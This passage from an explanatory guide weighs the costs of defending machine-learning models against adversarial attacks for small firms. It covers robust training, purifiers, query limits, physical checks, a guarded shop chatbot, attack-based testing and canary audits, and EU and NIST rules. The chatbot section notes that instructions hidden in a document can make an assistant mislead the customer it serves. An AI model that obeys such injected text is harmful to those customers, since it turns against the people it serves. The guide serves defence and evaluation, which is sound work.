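The threshold also rises if the attackers are weak. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a robust model stopped nearly all of those attacks, it would gain only about 20 points over the undefended one, and the CIFAR-10 thresholds would rise to about 27% for equal costs and 0.4% for a cost ratio of 100.

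Training costs much less than Raff and colleagues suggest. They write that a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one, but the usual ten-step recipe takes about 9 to 11 times as much, and the faster ones take less. The lasting expense is the lost clean accuracy. If an ordinary error costs $1 (c), a successful attack costs $100 (C) and 0.3% of inputs are attacked, the average robust CIFAR-10 model saves about 16 cents per input in successful attacks and loses 7.6 cents in extra ordinary errors, so it would repay a $60 training bill after some 700 inputs. If 0.1% of inputs are attacked, it would lose about 2 cents per input overall, or $224 a day at 10,000 inputs a day, however little the training cost.

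A firm can improve these odds by using the robust model only where attacks are likely, such as on uploads from new accounts or decisions about large sums. If 5% of the inputs contain 80% of the attacks, q is 16 times as high in that group as overall. An overall rate of 0.02%, far too low to justify a robust model for everyone, becomes 0.32% among the risky inputs. Attackers who notice will try to look like established customers, but that takes time and money.

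### Attackers respond to what is deployed

The formula's main weakness is that it treats q as fixed. A criminal who finds a method that works will repeat it and may sell it, so a rate measured before the first success is little help in predicting the rate afterwards. Raff and colleagues accept this point. They write that robustness should at least be part of a company's long-term plans, and that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. AI agents that can write adaptive attacks will probably make this happen sooner.

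They also list organisations that should act sooner: governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Robust training also matters when customers receive the model itself, as Cylance's did, because anyone can then take it apart. This applies to small companies too, since a ten-person firm that sells a camera with a model inside gives every buyer a copy to study.

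A robust model also protects less against an attacker who keeps trying. An average CIFAR-10 model resists 53.44% of attacked pictures, but an attacker often needs only one success and can choose which picture to use. If the results for different pictures were independent, at least one of three attacks would succeed 85% of the time, and at least one of five 96% of the time. A robust model therefore protects much better when something else limits the number of attempts.

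A firm can also measure q instead of guessing. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, whether or not anyone is worried about attacks. The checker doesn't have to see the perturbation, because a successful adversarial example shows up as a strange mistake on an easy picture. If 2,100 random inputs contain no such mistakes, the firm can be 95% confident that q is below 0.14%, at least for attacks that succeed. At ten seconds per picture, the check takes about six hours. The firm would need to repeat it, because the result applies only to the period the sample came from.

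### What each defence costs to run

Rental prices differ between providers and change often, so the costs below assume $3 an hour for a data-centre graphics card such as an H100.

Training at CIFAR-10 scale is so inexpensive that running three defences costs less in total than a day of an engineer's time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports training times for a ResNet-18 on a single card of this class. Standard adversarial training took 1 hour 22 minutes, which comes to about $4. TRADES took 3 hours 47 minutes, or $11, and noise training for randomised smoothing took eight minutes, or 40 cents.

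Defences that run at each prediction add computing time for every input, and this accumulates over time. The table applies timings from the earlier experiments to a service that receives 10,000 inputs a day.

| Defence | Extra time per input | Extra card time per day | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model of the same size | none | none | none |
| Four-step diffusion purifier, four passes per decision | 4.2 s | 11.7 hours | $35 |
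| Smoothing certificate, CIFAR-10 picture | 9.8 s | 27 hours | $82 |
| Smoothing certificate, ImageNet photograph | 123.5 s | 343 hours | $1,029 |

The purifier needs no training of its own, but running it for two days costs more than a modest adversarial training run, and running it for a year costs nearly $13,000. Certifying every ImageNet photograph would take more than 14 GPUs running continuously.

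### An image classifier behind a web interface

For a company that sorts its customers' photographs, for example, the best affordable defence is to download a transformer that someone else trained robustly and fine-tune small added layers with single-step adversarial training. One such run took 3.3 hours in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments. Three runs, some failures and the testing might take 20 hours and cost $60. Larger collections of photographs would take proportionally longer.

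Judging by Zhao and Bagchi's results on object photographs, at least four in ten pictures attacked at 8/255 would still fool the model. The attacker may also make larger changes.

Controls outside the model have to cover the rest. Raff and colleagues suggest making predictions harder to get, for instance by requiring a payment card to open an account. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, a 1,000-query Square attack on a single picture would take ten days, and copying the model with 50,000 queries would take more than a year. Attackers can open several accounts, so the limit works best when opening each one takes money or effort.

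The interface should return only a label, without probabilities. This stops attacks that follow small changes in the score, but others, such as the Boundary attack, need only labels. Hiding the probabilities also has no effect on adversarial examples built using the public model the company started from, which is a good reason to start from a robust one. Raff and colleagues also recommend replacing the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that old attacks stop working. They cite evidence that attackers do much worse when their knowledge of the model is inexact. However, a retrained version of the same public model may still share many of its weaknesses.

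Finally, a person should review the decisions where a mistake would be expensive. If 1% of 10,000 daily pictures need review and each takes 20 seconds, this takes about half an hour a day.

### A camera on a small board

Suppose a small manufacturer makes a camera that opens a car-park barrier when it recognises a permitted type of vehicle. The defence has to run on the device, which rules out purification and smoothing but not adversarial training. For CIFAR-10-sized images, a few training runs and tests would cost less than $50. Training on full-sized photographs would take far longer, but starting from a downloaded robust network avoids most of that extra time. If the network is too large for the board, the manufacturer can use it as the teacher for a smaller one.

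Small robust networks keep about 44% to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. That is the wrong attack to measure for this device, because someone who wants to open the barrier is more likely to hold up a printed picture or stick a pattern on a car than to alter pixel values slightly. The known patch filters fit on such a board, but their published results are for attackers who don't know about them.

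Simple physical checks are a better use of the money. A weight or loop sensor in the road can confirm that a vehicle is present, and a number plate or key fob can identify it. Then a sticker that fools the camera isn't enough to open the barrier. Raff and colleagues make the same point about the tax fraud, where in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made the face check much less important.

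The manufacturer also has to assume that somebody will buy a camera and extract the network. Encrypted storage and a locked debugging port slow this down. Being able to send out a new model matters more, because that's the only remedy once a working pattern circulates. Owners can limit the damage by logging each opening with the picture that triggered it, since an attacker who knows that a person may review the picture has to fool people as well as the network.

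### A chatbot on a hosted model

A shop that runs its assistant on another company's language model can't train that model adversarially, but it can put a small guard in front of it. The guard is fast enough even on an ordinary processor. At 50 milliseconds per request, 100,000 requests a day take about 83 minutes of processor time. Renting a graphics card around the clock would cost $72 a day, or about $2,200 a month, and the card would be unused most of the time.

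Handling the alarms is the expensive part. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking each one by hand for 30 seconds would take one person more than eight hours a day. A larger model can check them instead. The fee depends on the provider and the length of the requests, but it applies to only about one request in a hundred.

Even so, the guard and the judge will miss some attacks, particularly ones written to evade the guard. The damage then depends on what the assistant can do. It can look up orders, but only for the customer who has logged in. It can draft an email to a supplier, but a person sends it. Ordinary code, not the language model, determines whether a discount is valid, and refunds above a fixed sum need approval. These limits reduce C in the break-even formula, and they work just as well against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

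Even with these limits, the assistant can give wrong or offensive answers, and an instruction hidden in a document can make it mislead the customer it is serving. The list of actions that need staff approval should be short, because approval loses its value when staff get so many requests that they stop reading them. The shop shouldn't let the assistant learn directly from its conversations. Microsoft's Tay learned this way without anyone reviewing the changes, and Raff and colleagues judge that such reviews would have been a small burden compared with the public embarrassment.

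### Low-cost testing

For an adversarially trained model, a convincing test is within reach. The slowest gradient-based part of AutoAttack is a targeted attack, which tries to push each picture towards several wrong labels in turn. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented a single attack that does nearly as well. It begins with the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss and then switches to the DLR loss:

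−(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, maxᵢ≠y zᵢ is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The numerator measures the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The denominator makes the loss independent of scale, so multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, can't hide a network's weakness. In the best version, the first few steps also push the picture away from an unlikely label, which gives the main attack a better starting point.

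On a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, this attack left 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds on an H100, while the targeted attack left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds. Across the 12 models tested, the two attacks' results differed by less than 0.2 points on 11 and by 0.7 on the other. On four models for which Al-Najjar and Jelasity used more restarts, the attack reduced the running time by less than half.

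On the first model, the quick attack costs 23 cents and the full AutoAttack costs $1.62. A small firm can therefore use the quick attack to compare training runs and still afford the full AutoAttack on the network it plans to deploy. Testing on fewer pictures saves more money but makes the result less exact. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points. A model that uses a filter, rounding or randomness still needs an attack designed for that defence.

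Jung and Szyller propose a different test, which looks for a model's weakest points instead of its average. They plant canaries, a few training pictures with deliberately wrong labels, and later check how easily an attack can push the model back to the right ones. To choose the pictures, they use an ordinary robust model and calculate for each picture x

m(x) − ε‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁

where m(x) is the lead of the correct label's logit over the runner-up's. The second term estimates how much of that lead an attacker with budget ε could remove, by the same reasoning as FGSM. The 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest scores, 1% of the training set, get the runner-up's label, and Jung and Szyller train a new model on the altered data.

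After standard adversarial training, the model had learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries. An attack within 8/255 restored the right label for 91.10% of those, while ordinary attacks on the test pictures succeeded 36.82% of the time. With TRADES, which had almost the same robust accuracy as standard adversarial training, the attack restored the right label for 64.29%.

The attack behind the 91% figure pushes each picture towards the label it actually looks like, which should be easier than pushing it away, so the figure doesn't estimate what a real attacker would achieve. Jung and Szyller also ran a control with similar pictures whose labels they hadn't changed. When the model already mistook such a picture for the runner-up class, an attack corrected the mistake 99.16% of the time, more often than for the canaries. The wrong labels therefore mainly made such mistakes more common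 and didn't create a new weakness.

The audit requires at least one more training run, which costs about $4 in this setting, and takes under a minute to evaluate. It tests a specially trained copy rather than the model in use, and robustness can vary a lot between runs of the same fast recipe. A small firm could use the audit to compare recipes, but running AutoAttack on the final network is a higher priority. The firm can also learn much about the network's weak points without retraining, by recording the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each test picture and checking which classes fail at the smallest budgets.

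### What official guidance asks

The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific legal duty. Article 15 requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider those two words crucial, because their survey showed that outsiders' access varies so much between systems. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or require a particular defence.

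Small companies get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines under the Act, but no exemption from Article 15. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a company needs to check which date applies to its product. A shop's chatbot will normally fall outside the high-risk class, and the main requirement is then to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine.

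The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations identify the risks of each system, measure them, decide how to handle them and make someone responsible. A separate NIST publication classifies attacks on machine learning and the known defences against them, with the defences' limitations. Neither document sets a test that a model has to pass.

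For a small firm, both approaches amount to writing a short assessment of each model. Raff and colleagues recommend a similar assessment, which starts by listing the models in use and the plausible attacks on each. The firm can add who can query the model, what a successful attack would cost, how often manual checks have found one, and how accurate the deployed version was under a named attack. It should update the assessment whenever the model, the filter or the assistant's permissions change.
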